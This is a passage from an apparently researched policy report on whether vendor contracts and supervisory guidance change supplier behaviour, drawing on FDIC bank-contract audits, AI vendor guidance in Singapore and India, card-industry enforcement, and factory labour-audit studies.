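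Joint audits should be easier to arrange than joint threats because they can save the vendor money too. If 200 lenders each spend two days at the vendor's offices, its staff lose 400 days to visitors, while one joint team might need ten days. Each lender would still have to test the tool on its own borrowers, as with a shared validation. For AI, good evidence would be a joint audit that found a fault and got the vendor to fix it, but so far there is no clear public example.

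## Whether banks obtain the terms their supervisors ask for

When a supervisor publishes guidance on vendor contracts, every bank it licenses gets the same list of terms to ask for. The shared list partly coordinates buyers' demands, which small buyers struggle to do on their own. Anyone with access to the signed contracts can then count how many include those terms, as an American watchdog did in 2017. Its review was not about AI, but it is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the recommended terms end up in contracts.

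### Forty-eight contracts at nineteen banks

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and supervises many of America's smaller banks. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog inside the agency, reviewed 48 contracts between 19 of those banks and their technology suppliers. Banks use such suppliers for critical work like loan servicing and keeping account records. The OIG checked whether each contract specified how the supplier would keep the service running after a disruption (business continuity) and how it would respond to a cyberattack.

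The table combines figures from ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Watchdog Highlights Gaps in Banks’ Vendor Contracts* (2017) and Ginovsky's *FDIC’s IG finds troubling lapses in tech contracts*.

| What the OIG looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| Bank had done both a risk assessment and a due diligence review | 8 of 19 banks |
| Bank had done only the risk assessment | 7 of 19 |
| Bank had done only the due diligence review | 2 of 19 |
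| Bank had done neither | 2 of 19 |
| Contract covered business continuity in detail | 42% of contracts |
| Contract covered it only in general terms | 10% |
| Contract did not cover it | Nearly half |
| Contract covered security and confidentiality in detail | 65% |
| Contract covered performance standards in detail | 23% |
| Bank's contracts let the supplier use subcontractors | 18 of 19 banks |
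| Bank had documented any thought about subcontractors | 4 of 19 |

Many of the clauses that did exist were too limited to be useful. Most contracts required the supplier to tell the bank about an intrusion but didn't cover how the supplier would assess the damage or who would inform the authorities. They typically gave the bank no remedy if the supplier failed to respond properly. More than half required some regular reporting, though usually only audited accounts and independent reviews, the attestations that sceptics complain about.

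Supervisors had already given the banks instructions. Reinhart's *FDIC Audit Finds Banks Falling Short* lists nine guidance documents and other supervisory materials that the OIG used as criteria. They included security standards directing banks to bind suppliers by contract, and FDIC guidance on third-party risk from June 2008. Banks therefore had more than eight years to put the 2008 guidance into their contracts, and some contracts would have come up for renewal in that time.

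One explanation is that suppliers wrote most of the contracts, as the OIG thought. Many looked like standard forms with a generic description of the customer. The OIG also suspected that some banks lacked the expertise to judge the risks or negotiate over them. Contracts for larger banks, and those with suppliers of core banking systems, typically had more detail. This fits the view that the stronger party decides which norms spread, although larger banks also have more lawyers, which could explain the extra detail in their contracts.

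The supervisors were partly at fault as well. Their guidance used phrases such as "timely notification" without defining them, and most contracts did not define them either. A bank could follow the guidance almost word for word and still not know whether its supplier had to notify it within an hour or a month.

The sample is too small and too selective to describe American banking as a whole. The OIG chose the banks without statistical sampling, and 15 of the 19 had assets of at least $250 million, according to American Banker's *Banks fail to enforce cybersecurity standards on third-party providers*. The OIG relied on documents examiners had collected and contacted neither the banks nor the suppliers. Some banks may have assessed a risk without writing it down. But this doesn't explain the gaps in the contracts, because a continuity clause is hard to enforce if it isn't in the contract or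 its attachments.

### What happened afterwards

The OIG recommended that the FDIC keep reminding banks of the risks and carry out a follow-up study after giving banks time to improve. *OIG Issues Report on FDIC-Supervised Institutions’ Contracts with Technology Service Providers Summary* attributes part of the problem to timing, since the FDIC and other regulators had recently taken several steps that needed longer to have an effect. The FDIC agreed to both recommendations and planned to finish a review across many banks by October 2018.

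In April 2019 the FDIC wrote to the banks it supervises that its examiners were still finding the same gaps. The letter, *Technology Service Provider Contracts* (2019), describes contracts with no continuity plan, no standard for how quickly the supplier must recover, no remedy if it recovers late, and key terms still undefined. Orrick's *FDIC issues guidance on gaps in technology service provider contracts* (2019) points out that the letter repeated the OIG's themes without mentioning its report. The letter gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much contracts improved between 2017 and 2019, if at all.

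The FDIC warned that long contracts and those that renew automatically were more likely to have gaps. If a bank's contract renews every year and nobody renegotiates it, new AI guidance can take effect without changing the supplier's obligations.

The letter also told banks whose contracts fall short to assess the risk and add "compensating controls", such as obtaining more documents from the supplier or changing their own continuity plans. This is sensible for a bank in the middle of a ten-year contract, but it lets a bank satisfy its examiner without obtaining the missing term. An Indian lender can do much the same under RBI's draft when a provider discloses too little about its model.

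More recent surveys suggest that many small banks still lack basic contract rights. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) cites a survey in which only 58% of community and midsize banks had the right to audit their IT provider. The law firm Jones Walker surveyed 125 executives at American banks with less than $50 billion in assets (American Banker, *Community banks are falling short on vendor oversight*). About 99% relied on suppliers for at least part of their cybersecurity, but only 23% required suppliers to cover the costs of a data breach (Banking Dive). These surveys asked different questions from the OIG, so they can't show a trend.

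It is harder to find out whether banks use the rights they do have. In 2017 the OIG found limited evidence that banks were monitoring contracts after signing them. Understaffing is one likely reason. ABA Banking Journal's *Third-party risk management teams remain small while vendor use grows* (2026) reports a survey by Ncontracts, which sells compliance software, in which 63% of financial institutions had one or two people working full-time on third-party risk and another 13% had nobody. More than half managed at least 300 vendors. Two people who each work 230 days a year could spend about a day and a half on each of 300 vendors, which is enough time to read a certificate but not to test a model.

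A bank might reasonably leave its audit right unused if the government already examines the supplier. American regulators examine banks' suppliers under the Bank Service Company Act. Between 2020 and 2023 they carried out 173 examinations, 55 of which covered the 16 largest and most complex suppliers. But the FDIC's Office of Inspector General audited the programme for the largest suppliers and could not determine whether it worked, because the FDIC had set no measurable goals for it (*Significant Service Provider Examination Program*, 2025).

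Regulators automatically send a report on a supplier to its client banks only if the supplier gets one of the two worst ratings out of five. Clients of other suppliers have to request the report. Two trade associations told the OIG that banks still struggled to obtain the reports and that the reports were out of date by the time they arrived. The FDIC has since told its regional offices to aim to handle each request within 45 days.

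FDIC officials told the OIG that they did not want to suggest that managing vendors was the regulator's job. That is reasonable, but it could allow a bank to rely on the examination while the FDIC relies on the bank. Even a prompt report might contain little about unfair AI, because the FDIC is most concerned that a vendor's failure could cause a bank to fail.

### Whether AI contracts look any better

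Nobody has published a similar count of AI contracts, so the evidence is mostly what banks and their trade associations say about vendors. Both have a reason to exaggerate, because a supervisor may stop requiring a term if it believes banks can't get it. Still, banks in several countries describe similar problems.

In its January 2026 response to Singapore's draft guidelines, ASIFMA reported that financial firms were worried about frequent, unannounced changes to vendors' AI products and had little information about the data used to train third-party models. In at least some contracts, then, the notice clause is missing, too narrow or ignored. A bank that learns of an update afterwards cannot retest the model before the update takes effect.

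ASIFMA mostly asked to narrow the expectation. It wanted notice duties to focus on general-purpose AI providers that a firm contracts with directly. In the earlier example, nobody might then have to notify the Indian lender, because the Bengaluru vendor sells a specialised tool and the foundation model's developer has no contract with the lender. ASIFMA also proposed limiting the scope to high-impact AI or AI sold for customer-facing use, which would bring the credit tool back into scope.

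Most ASIFMA members also wanted the guidelines to exclude AI that a supplier uses for its own work. Suppose a lender hires a debt-collection agency, and the agency starts using AI to decide which borrowers to call first. The lender didn't buy the AI and may not know about it. ASIFMA argued that a bank can't apply controls designed for its own models to software that runs entirely inside another company. It also warned that almost every supplier would soon be in scope. These objections are reasonable for the agency's email assistant, but less so for a system that decides which borrowers to call. The final guidelines still cover AI that third parties operate, so MAS does not appear to have granted the full exclusion.

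The handbook that MAS developed with the industry also addresses vendors that withhold information. According to Fintech News Singapore, vendors tend to decline requests for information about training data, often because they consider it commercially sensitive, and most financial firms have no documented process for deciding whether to press them. The handbook includes a template called an AI Card, on which vendors describe a model's purpose, limits and training data. It also suggests three substitutes for disclosure: a vendor's promise to cover certain losses, an outside expert's review, or testing by the buyer.

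Fintech News Singapore adds that most vendors will agree to give notice of material AI changes if the buyer asks. It gives no figures, but if this is right, some of the unannounced changes that bother ASIFMA's members come from contracts written before buyers thought to ask for notice. The handbook's consortium includes Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Nvidia, so its advice on questioning vendors was written partly by companies that banks find hard to question.

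### What a bank can learn by testing

Buyers can make up for missing disclosure by testing the system themselves, which MAS calls compensatory testing. Of the substitutes, this depends least on the vendor's goodwill. The earlier test on 2,000 past loans would serve this purpose if the lender ran it itself.

The test needs enough loans to be reliable. Among the borrowers who had repaid, the tool refused 170 of 850 women and 75 of 750 men. If it treated the two groups alike, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. A small lender with only 200 past loans and the same proportions would find the same gap of ten percentage points, but among only about 85 women and 75 men. A gap that large would arise by chance roughly 8% of the time, so the vendor could plausibly dismiss it as bad luck. Small lenders therefore learn the least from testing, and they also have the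 least power to demand the vendor's own results.

Testing can also reveal some changes that vendors do not announce. The lender could resubmit the same 200 old applications every month and compare the scores. If many scores change at once, the model has probably changed, and the lender should run the full test again. Some models give slightly different answers each time, so the lender would first need to measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. It should also check that the vendor's contract allows repeated testing.

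But a test of this kind can't show the lender why the tool refuses more women or how to fix it. MAS's draft also left unclear when a bank should run one. Compensatory testing is triggered when disclosure is "inadequate", and ASIFMA asked MAS what that means for commercial and open-source models. Without an answer, a bank could treat the vendor's brochure as adequate disclosure and skip the test.

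### How well firms understand the AI they buy

If contracts gave firms the information they needed, the firms should understand the AI they use. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a 2024 survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 46% said they had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% said they had a complete one. The main reason for the gap was third-party models, which made up a third of the firms' uses of AI, up from 17% in the 2022 survey. Because firms rated themselves, some of those claiming complete understanding probably overstated it.

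A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) reported in August 2025 on a survey of 612 financial firms, of which 127 were using or developing AI. Only 15% of those 127 used tools that help explain a model's decisions, and 18% kept audit logs. Some 35% checked for bias and fairness, mostly during development rather than after deployment. These figures predate RBI's new guidance on models by more than a year, so they are a useful baseline for measuring its effect. However, they cover only firms' own practices, and a firm that keeps no audit logs may still have excellent terms in its vendor contract.

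Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, and other authorities held a workshop on AI and financial stability in October 2025 for more than 50 people from finance, government and universities. They heard that most AI providers operate outside financial regulation, which leaves banks and authorities with little idea of how a provider might fail. OSFI's *FIFAI II* reports a poll in which participants could choose two measures against third-party risk. New legislation on AI providers got 52%, common testing and certification 44%, stronger disclosure requirements 33%, and moving to other suppliers 27%. The participants included supervisors and academics, so the poll does not reflect the views of banks alone. But the preference for legislation suggests that many of those present did not expect contracts to be enough.

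### What American banks ask for

Small American banks complain most about suppliers they cannot replace. In September 2026, regulators acknowledged that suppliers of core banking systems sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' due diligence (Campbell 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Community bank executives want regulatory standards that account for the risk they take on from AI vendors (Ni 2026, *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*).

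*Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (Consumer Bankers Association, 2026) draws on a roundtable that four trade groups for banks and financial technology firms held with banks, current and former regulators, and vendors including Anthropic. It reports that banks frequently could not get the information, audit rights or contractual protections they wanted from large cloud and AI companies. Banks also had trouble with smaller vendors, because many had never heard of the rules banks had to follow and didn't know why banks were asking.

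Banks found the existing guidance useful in negotiations because, when a vendor resisted, they could point to the relevant passage and explain that their regulator expected an answer. They worried about losing this leverage if regulators made the guidance shorter and more general. One participant was already unhappy that regulators had left generative AI and AI agents out of their revised guidance on models. This supports the view that supervisors can strengthen a buyer's bargaining position even with non-binding guidance, although the evidence comes from participants' accounts and not from their contracts.

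The trade groups want regulators to keep the detail but not to criticise banks for failing to obtain information that is "not commercially obtainable". These requests are in tension. A bank's best argument to a vendor is that examiners will criticise it if it doesn't get the clause. That argument is much weaker if the vendor knows the examiner will excuse the bank, and each successful refusal makes the information look harder for the next bank to obtain.

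A better proposal in the same report would let banks tell regulators when a vendor refuses reasonable requests. Regulators could then see which vendors refuse repeatedly and, where the law allows, examine those first. The groups note that only a handful of cloud companies and model developers matter here, so regulators would not need many examiners to make the threat of examination credible.

The FDIC is also in early talks with trade groups about an organisation that would certify technology vendors (Lucy, 2026, *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*). This could spare a bank with two risk staff a lot of duplicated work. Its usefulness for AI would depend on whether the certifiers tested the models or only read the vendor's policies.

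### How the card industry enforces its terms

Card payments show that a safety standard can spread widely through contracts when someone in the chain can punish those who ignore it. Any business that handles card data is supposed to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which in most places is a contractual duty, not a law. The main card networks issued the first version in December 2004. The standard's 12 main requirements cover matters such as encrypting card numbers and testing security systems.

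Card networks such as Visa have rules that make acquirers, the banks that process payments for shops, responsible for their shops' compliance with the standard. The acquirer writes the standard into its contract with each shop. The shop must also make sure that suppliers handling card data for it comply. If a shop falls short, the network can fine the acquirer, which usually recovers the money from the shop under their contract. A shop that keeps refusing to comply can lose the ability to accept cards. The largest shops need a formal assessment every year, while most small ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire.

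In December 2006 Visa announced that it would fine American acquirers between $5,000 and $25,000 a month for each large or medium-sized merchant that missed its deadline the following year. It also set aside $20 million to reward acquirers whose merchants complied. At the time, about a third of the largest merchants had shown that they met the standard. By the end of 2007, Visa reported that this share had risen to 77%, and that the share of medium-sized merchants had risen from about 15% to 62%. There was no comparison group, and some of these merchants were probably working towards compliance anyway. Even so, this change was much faster than any in the FDIC's records.

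Merchants found it harder to stay compliant. Verizon, which sells security assessments, has published the share of organisations that were still meeting every requirement when its assessors checked them between annual validations. It was 20% in 2014, 55.4% in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. These organisations are Verizon's clients, not a random sample, and missing one small requirement makes an organisation non-compliant. But the figures fit the sceptics' view that many firms prepare for the annual check and then let their compliance lapse.

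Passing the check also does not guarantee safety. The American retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013. Within weeks, thieves got into its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor and went on to take about 40 million card numbers.

AI contracts lack several features that help the card networks enforce their security rules. A merchant can't easily do without Visa, so Visa can insist on its terms, whereas a lender in Pune has to make demands of a developer much larger than itself. An assessor can check whether a shop encrypts card numbers, but the industry has no agreed measure of a fair credit score. The card companies also have a reason to pay for enforcement, because they lose money and customers' trust when thieves steal card numbers, whereas wrongly refusing a good borrower mainly hurts the borrower.

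A supervisor could copy part of this system by charging a bank for every month that it used a high-risk model without the right to audit it. The bank would then know how much the missing clause cost and could tell the vendor. RBI's guidance and MAS's guidelines contain no such charge.

### What would settle the question

In September 2026, American regulators proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk, which they now consider "overly detailed", with a shorter text that leaves more to each bank's judgement. The change would allow a comparison of the terms banks obtain from suppliers under each version. Morrison Foerster, in *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), expects banks to remain responsible for what their suppliers do. The regulators have extended the comment deadline to 16 December and will withdraw the old guidance once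 the new text is final, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

If banks are right that detailed guidance gives them leverage, contracts signed after the guidance became less detailed should contain fewer audit rights and weaker notice clauses than earlier ones. If the contracts are similar, the detail probably mattered less than banks believe. The opposite test is possible in India, where the RBI has just added expectations about models. Examiners in both countries could collect the contracts during ordinary inspections, as examiners did for the OIG.

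Comparing the lenders' contracts from before and after the guidance could mislead, because AI vendors may be changing their terms for all customers. Researchers should therefore also collect the same vendors' contracts with hospitals and retailers, which the banking guidance does not cover. If audit rights become more common in the Indian lenders' contracts but not in the others, the guidance is the most likely cause. If the increase is the same in both groups, either something else caused it or the banks' terms are spreading to other customers.

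The sample would have to be much larger than the OIG's. Suppose 58% of contracts now include an audit right, the same as the share of small American banks that reported having one. To have a good chance of detecting a rise to 70%, researchers would need about 250 contracts from each period. With 48 from each, they could reliably detect only a rise of about 25 percentage points or more. They would need larger samples if many of the contracts came from the same few banks or vendors, since such contracts tend to resemble one another.

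For each contract, the examiner should also ask when the bank last used its audit right, what it found, and whether the vendor changed anything in response. The bank should be able to produce the vendor's last notice of a model change and the test the bank ran after receiving it. If the vendor has updated the model four times and the bank has no notices or tests, even a well-drafted clause has not worked.

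## Whether multinational clients change what their suppliers do

A supplier may carry on as before even when its client has signed a good clause and uses its right to audit. The best evidence on this comes from factories, and none of it is about AI. Since the early 1990s, clothing and shoe brands have required suppliers to follow rules on safety, hours and pay in countries where the government often fails to enforce its own labour law. Researchers have followed many of those factories, and in a few cases they could separate the effect of the client's demand from what would have happened anyway.

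How well the results apply to AI depends on the supplier. A company in Pune that processes claims for a German insurer is in much the same position as a garment factory. Its client is large and foreign, other companies want the work, and the people the rules protect usually have no contract with the client. A foundation model developer is in a much stronger position, so a threat that works on a factory may not work on it.

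Inspecting AI tools also differs from inspecting factories. An auditor can see a locked fire exit, but can't tell from visiting a vendor's office that a scoring tool refuses too many creditworthy women. However, a lender can test the tool on its own past loans without warning the vendor, while a factory manager who knows an audit is coming can unlock the exit that morning.

### When a failed audit costs orders

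The clothing retailer Gap changed what happened to suppliers that failed its labour audits, which created an unusually good test of whether a client can change what its suppliers do. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) uses Gap's records on 1,366 factories in 33 countries between 2010 and 2019. Auditors, most of them Gap employees, visited each factory about once a year for a day or two to check fire exits and payroll records and interview workers. A formula converted the violations they found, in more than 700 categories, into a score, and any factory below a fixed threshold failed.

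Amengual and Distelhorst compared factories just below the passing threshold with factories just above it, because failing factories as a whole were worse to begin with. A factory might miss by a point because a power cut that month had forced its workers into overtime. Managers could not aim for an exact score, and auditors learned it only after returning to the office and entering the violations. Whether a factory near the threshold passed or failed was therefore close to chance, and any later difference between the two groups was probably caused by failing the audit.

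Until 2016, a factory that failed an audit got more attention and advice from Gap's social responsibility staff, but was about as likely to keep Gap's business as one that passed. From mid-2016, the managers who placed orders also told failing factories to pass the next audit or risk losing the business. Gap usually gave them one more chance, and it began dropping many more of the factories that failed twice.

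| Period | What followed a failed audit | Effect of failing on the next score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Advice and closer monitoring | –1.2 points | –4.0 to 1.6 |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | The same, under a new scoring system | –2.2 points | –19.6 to 15.1 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019 | Advice, monitoring and a threat to end orders | +11.6 points | 2.8 to 20.4 |

When Gap's orders were at stake, failing an audit raised a factory's next score by 0.8 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a factory from the middle of the range to roughly the top fifth. Failing also made the factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit. Amengual and Distelhorst found the improvement in separate audits by Better Work, a programme run by two international organisations, so the higher scores were not just the result of Gap's own auditors becoming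 more generous.

The middle row is weak evidence because it rests on only 172 audits and its interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the later one. The claim that advice alone did nothing therefore depends mostly on the years before 2015, when Gap scored audits differently. The method also describes only factories near the threshold, and those that failed badly might have tried harder or given up. Because Gap kept giving advice after 2016, its records can't show whether a threat would work without advice.

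*Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Distelhorst and Amengual, 2025), the later version of the study, found that threats worked best on suppliers with many competitors and on those that had long supplied Gap. Both groups had more to fear from losing the business. An outsourcing firm in Pune should respond in the same way if it has served one insurer for ten years and knows that five rivals want the contract.

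Even a client that punishes failure may give suppliers no reason to exceed the minimum standard. In *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin matched audits with purchase orders at a clothing and equipment retailer well known for its attention to labour conditions. The retailer persuaded factories to improve and dropped those with poor records. But orders did not rise when a factory's standards improved, and if anything, factories whose standards got worse tended to receive more orders. A credit-scoring vendor in that position would reduce the gap between men and women to the two percentage points in the contract, but no further.

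### From a committee on paper to one that meets

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. The government then required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and did little to enforce them.

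A group of 29 multinational buyers, including Walmart, Target and Gap, set out to enforce labor law themselves through the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports an experiment in which the Alliance started with a random half of 84 supplier factories, which together employed nearly 92,000 people. The other half would go through the programme later. Every factory already had a safety committee, at least on paper, so the experiment directly tested whether clients can reverse decoupling, where a supplier complies formally but not in practice.

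The Alliance gave four members of each committee two days of training. Each committee then wrote a plan with dates for each activity the law required, and several managers had to sign it. For six months the factory had to send evidence within two or three days of each activity, and the Alliance checked it by phone, by email and in person, sometimes without notice. A factory that repeatedly sent no evidence moved towards suspension, which would cut it off from all 29 buyers at once. Suspension was a credible threat, because the Alliance suspended 179 factories in its five and a half years.

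The pressure worked, but its effects were modest. After three to four months, compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the factories under pressure, and their committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. Physical safety and safety awareness, which Boudreau measured partly by sending trained assessors onto the factory floor, were 0.16 standard deviations higher. Effects of this size would move a factory ranked 50th out of 100 up to about 41st for compliance and 44th for safety.

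The share of workers who went to the factory clinic fell by 15–16% at the 62 factories with usable records. Officially recorded injuries, mostly minor ones, rose slightly, perhaps because workers had become more willing to report them. (AI buyers will face the same problem, because a vendor that starts to report incidents honestly will look worse than one that reports nothing.) Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity, so most factories could afford to comply and had not bothered to.

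Most of the gains came from well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. The equivalent in AI would be a vendor that faces the same clause and the same threat as its competitors but has nobody who can run a bias test. A client that wants results will have to teach that vendor or replace it.

Four to five months after the second visit, when the intensive checking had ended, the factories subject to it still complied better than the others. They also still scored higher on safety, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. No worker died at any of the 84 factories during the trial, so it can't show whether the committees prevent rare disasters, which was the buyers' reason for joining together. For the same reason, it would be hard to prove that contracts prevent rare but severe AI failures.

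The buyers could also tell a reluctant owner that Bangladeshi law, and not only Walmart, required the committee. In a country with no AI statute, a client can point only to its own contract. Toffel, Short and Ouellet found in *Codes in Context* that factories followed clients' codes more closely in countries with protective labour law and a free press, which suggests that private rules work better alongside public ones. The result on ISO 14001 and sulphur dioxide points the other way, since certification helped only where domestic law was less stringent. Both findings can hold if factories in well-regulated countries behave better overall but have less room to improve.

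### Why many factories did not improve

Most clients have never enforced their codes as firmly as the Alliance did. Nike had about 90 compliance staff in 21 countries in the early 2000s and graded its suppliers from A to D. Of 763 factories it graded more than once, 42% kept the same grade, 36% got a worse one and only 22% got a better one. Nike may have become stricter over time, which would lower grades without any factory getting worse. Even so, the record is disappointing for one of the industry's larger efforts.

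Results looked better in a longer Nike audit that relied more on documents. The 117 factories that went through it twice raised their average score from 64% to 70%. One explanation is that factories had learned to prepare their files, but that this did not mislead Nike's local staff, who knew the factories and gave the grades. A bank that judges an AI vendor by its questionnaire could likewise be measuring how well the vendor prepares its answers.

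Clients also undermined their own rules. Nike concluded that the way it bought shoes was causing the overtime that its code prohibited, according to work by the political scientist Richard Locke that Amengual and Distelhorst cite. When a client changes an order late but keeps the delivery date, the factory can either break the limit on hours or lose money. Riles (2021), in *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, a review of a book by the labour scholar Sarosh Kuruvilla, says one cause is that clients underfund their compliance departments and keep them separate from the departments that place orders. The people who know about the violations therefore have little say in who gets the work. Gap's results improved after it brought those two groups together.

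Kuruvilla is more pessimistic than Boudreau or the Gap researchers. *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) describes the gains from 25 years of private rules as limited and unstable in areas such as health and safety, and finds none in workers' freedom to organise. Whether workers are afraid to join a union is much harder for an auditor to check than the number of fire extinguishers.

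*Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling* (Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attributes the failure to the decoupling of practices from outcomes in an industry where outsiders can't see which practices produce which results. The study covered the Chinese suppliers of two brands. According to Harvard Business School's summary for managers, which has the same title, fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security were not predicted by a factory's audit scores, the share of its output that the brand bought, or the length of its relationship with the brand. Gap's long-term suppliers did improve most, but only after Gap began to threaten their orders. A long relationship with an undemanding client gives a supplier little reason to change.

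Many audits were also false. Cornell researchers examined 40,458 factory audits in 13 countries over seven years and judged about 45% of them unreliable (*Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, The Conversation). In China and India the share was more than half. The unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage law than the reliable ones. Riles adds that some Chinese factories hire coaches to help them pass. A client that moves its orders to the factories with the best scores may therefore reward the factories that are best at deceiving auditors, so a threat like Gap's needs to be backed by audits that are hard to fake.

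In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully, and industrial plants cut their pollution, when the auditors no longer depended on the plants they inspected. Plants there used to hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that those auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit on particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did. The researchers then tested independent auditing in a trial of 473 plants, 233 of which moved to the new system, according to 3ie, which supported the evaluation.

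Those plants answered to a state regulator rather than a foreign client, but the auditors would have the same incentives in either case. An AI vendor that needs a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate generally chooses and pays the firm that issues it, as the plants in Gujarat did. If a lender chose the auditor instead and added the fee to the price it paid the vendor, it would spend the same amount and could trust the report more.

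### What compliance cost suppliers in Costa Rica

If a supplier's costs rise after a client introduces a code of conduct, the supplier has probably changed something, because only filing a new policy would add almost nothing to its costs. In *Responsible Sourcing*, Alfaro-Ureña, Faber and colleagues (2022) looked for such changes in Costa Rica's records of sales and pay. Among 481 multinationals with subsidiaries there, they found 135 that had introduced a total of 165 new codes on working conditions. Multinationals usually enforce these codes with outside audits and by writing them into suppliers' contracts, as the researchers explain in *Responsible sourcing* on VoxEU.

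The researchers compared firms that already supplied a multinational when it introduced a code with firms that supplied other multinationals. Four years later, the first group had about 7% lower sales and 6% fewer employees than it otherwise would have had. Average monthly earnings rose by 1.5%, and those of the lowest-paid quarter of workers by 4.5%. The ratio of low-paid to well-paid workers fell by 14% according to the paper and by about 8% according to the VoxEU summary. A client might introduce a code when its suppliers were already changing, so the researchers also looked at codes that headquarters had imposed on suppliers worldwide.

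This is good but indirect evidence that the codes were more than "hot air", as the researchers put it. Payroll data can't show whether a supplier unlocked its fire exits, and it leaves out informal workers. But the effects were concentrated among smaller suppliers in less regulated service industries, and they were strongest when the multinational came from a country with strict labour rules. That description fits a small Indian service firm with a German client better than it fits a garment factory.

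The codes also hurt some suppliers and workers. The researchers estimate that the codes raised the cost of low-wage labour by about 12% and that suppliers could pass only about 80% of the increase on to the multinational. Some suppliers stopped selling to it. In the researchers' model of the whole economy, the roughly 30% of low-wage workers already at affected suppliers gained 8.1% in real income, while the rest lost 3.1% because demand for their work fell and prices rose. The gains and losses nearly cancel out, leaving a total gain of 0.2%.

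A costly AI clause could have similar results. If the German insurer wants a person to check every claim and won't pay more for it, the company in Pune may drop the insurer, cut staff elsewhere, or falsely say that a person checks every claim.

### Quality certificates in Indian software

India's software exporters had to satisfy foreign clients long before AI. In the 1990s, an American bank that wanted to send programming work to Bangalore had little idea which firms were good. Many exporters therefore got certified to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, or had assessors rate them on the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which Carnegie Mellon University had developed to help the US Department of Defense judge its software contractors. The CMM has five levels, from improvised work to a process the firm measures and keeps improving. Indian firms came to hold a large share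 of the world's top ratings.

Suppliers clearly adopted what clients asked for, but it is harder to tell whether their software got better. In 1999, the economists Arora and Asundi compared 95 Indian software firms and found that as firms grew, revenue rose more at certified firms than at uncertified ones. Better software could explain this, because satisfied clients pay more and come back. But certification could also have attracted richer clients without improving anything, and better firms may have been more likely to seek it.

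*Contingent Effects of Quality Signaling* (Gao, Gopal and Agarwal, 2010) treats the CMM rating as a signal to clients who can't observe quality directly, and examines why it benefited some firms more than others. To get the rating, a firm had to undergo a rigorous audit of how it built software, which was harder than completing a questionnaire. But a rating can be profitable even if the firm changed nothing to earn it. To learn whether quality improved, a researcher would need the number of defects in each firm's software before and after it was rated, and the same figures for similar firms that never applied.

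Even if certification did improve the software, the same approach might not make AI fairer, because a lender gets no immediate warning when its system refuses applicants unfairly. When a payment system crashes, an American bank knows at once that the code was bad and can take its work elsewhere. That gave Indian exporters a commercial reason to follow their new procedures in practice.

### AI inside outsourced work

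Service firms in India and the Philippines now use AI for client work such as summarising claims, drafting replies to customers and writing code. In 2025 Teleperformance, a French company with call centres in both countries, began introducing software that softens Indian workers' accents while they speak. A client may want to approve such a tool before anyone uses it, have callers told about it, or require a person to check what an AI system produces. Outsourcing contracts are mostly confidential, so there is little public evidence of how many contain these terms. A five-year contract signed in early 2022 probably has no terms on generative AI, because it predates ChatGPT.

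Clients can require consent and disclosure more easily than they can check for them. The German insurer can forbid the company in Pune from using AI without permission, but an employee with 80 claims to finish can still paste one into a chatbot. Blocking chatbots on office computers would stop some of this, but employees could still use their own phones. Disclosure to customers is easier to check, because the insurer can phone the call centre and listen for the announcement.

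Practice is most likely to depart from the contract in human review. Suppose an AI system recommends whether to pay each of 1,200 claims a day, and the contract requires a person to review every one. If the Pune company assigns two reviewers who each work seven hours, they have 42 seconds per claim, which is too little time to read a medical report. The company can still truthfully report full compliance, because the log will show that a person approved every decision. The insurer could calculate the time per claim from Munich if it asked for the number of reviewers and their hours.

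How the insurer pays also affects the Pune company's incentives. If it pays by the hour, the company loses revenue when AI makes the work faster, so it has little reason to use AI secretly. If it pays by the claim, the company keeps whatever it saves, and every minute of review reduces its profit. An insurer that switches to paying by the claim and adds a review clause in the same contract would be repeating Nike's mistake with overtime. The insurer could pay separately for reviewers' time, at a rate that assumes five minutes a claim, and then check that reviewers spent that time.

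### Kenya's moderators and data labellers

The best-documented failure of clients' standards in the AI industry concerns the workers who supply its data and moderate its platforms. Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, employed people in Nairobi to remove violent and sexual posts from Facebook and to label text for AI developers. It marketed itself as an ethical business that lifted people out of poverty.

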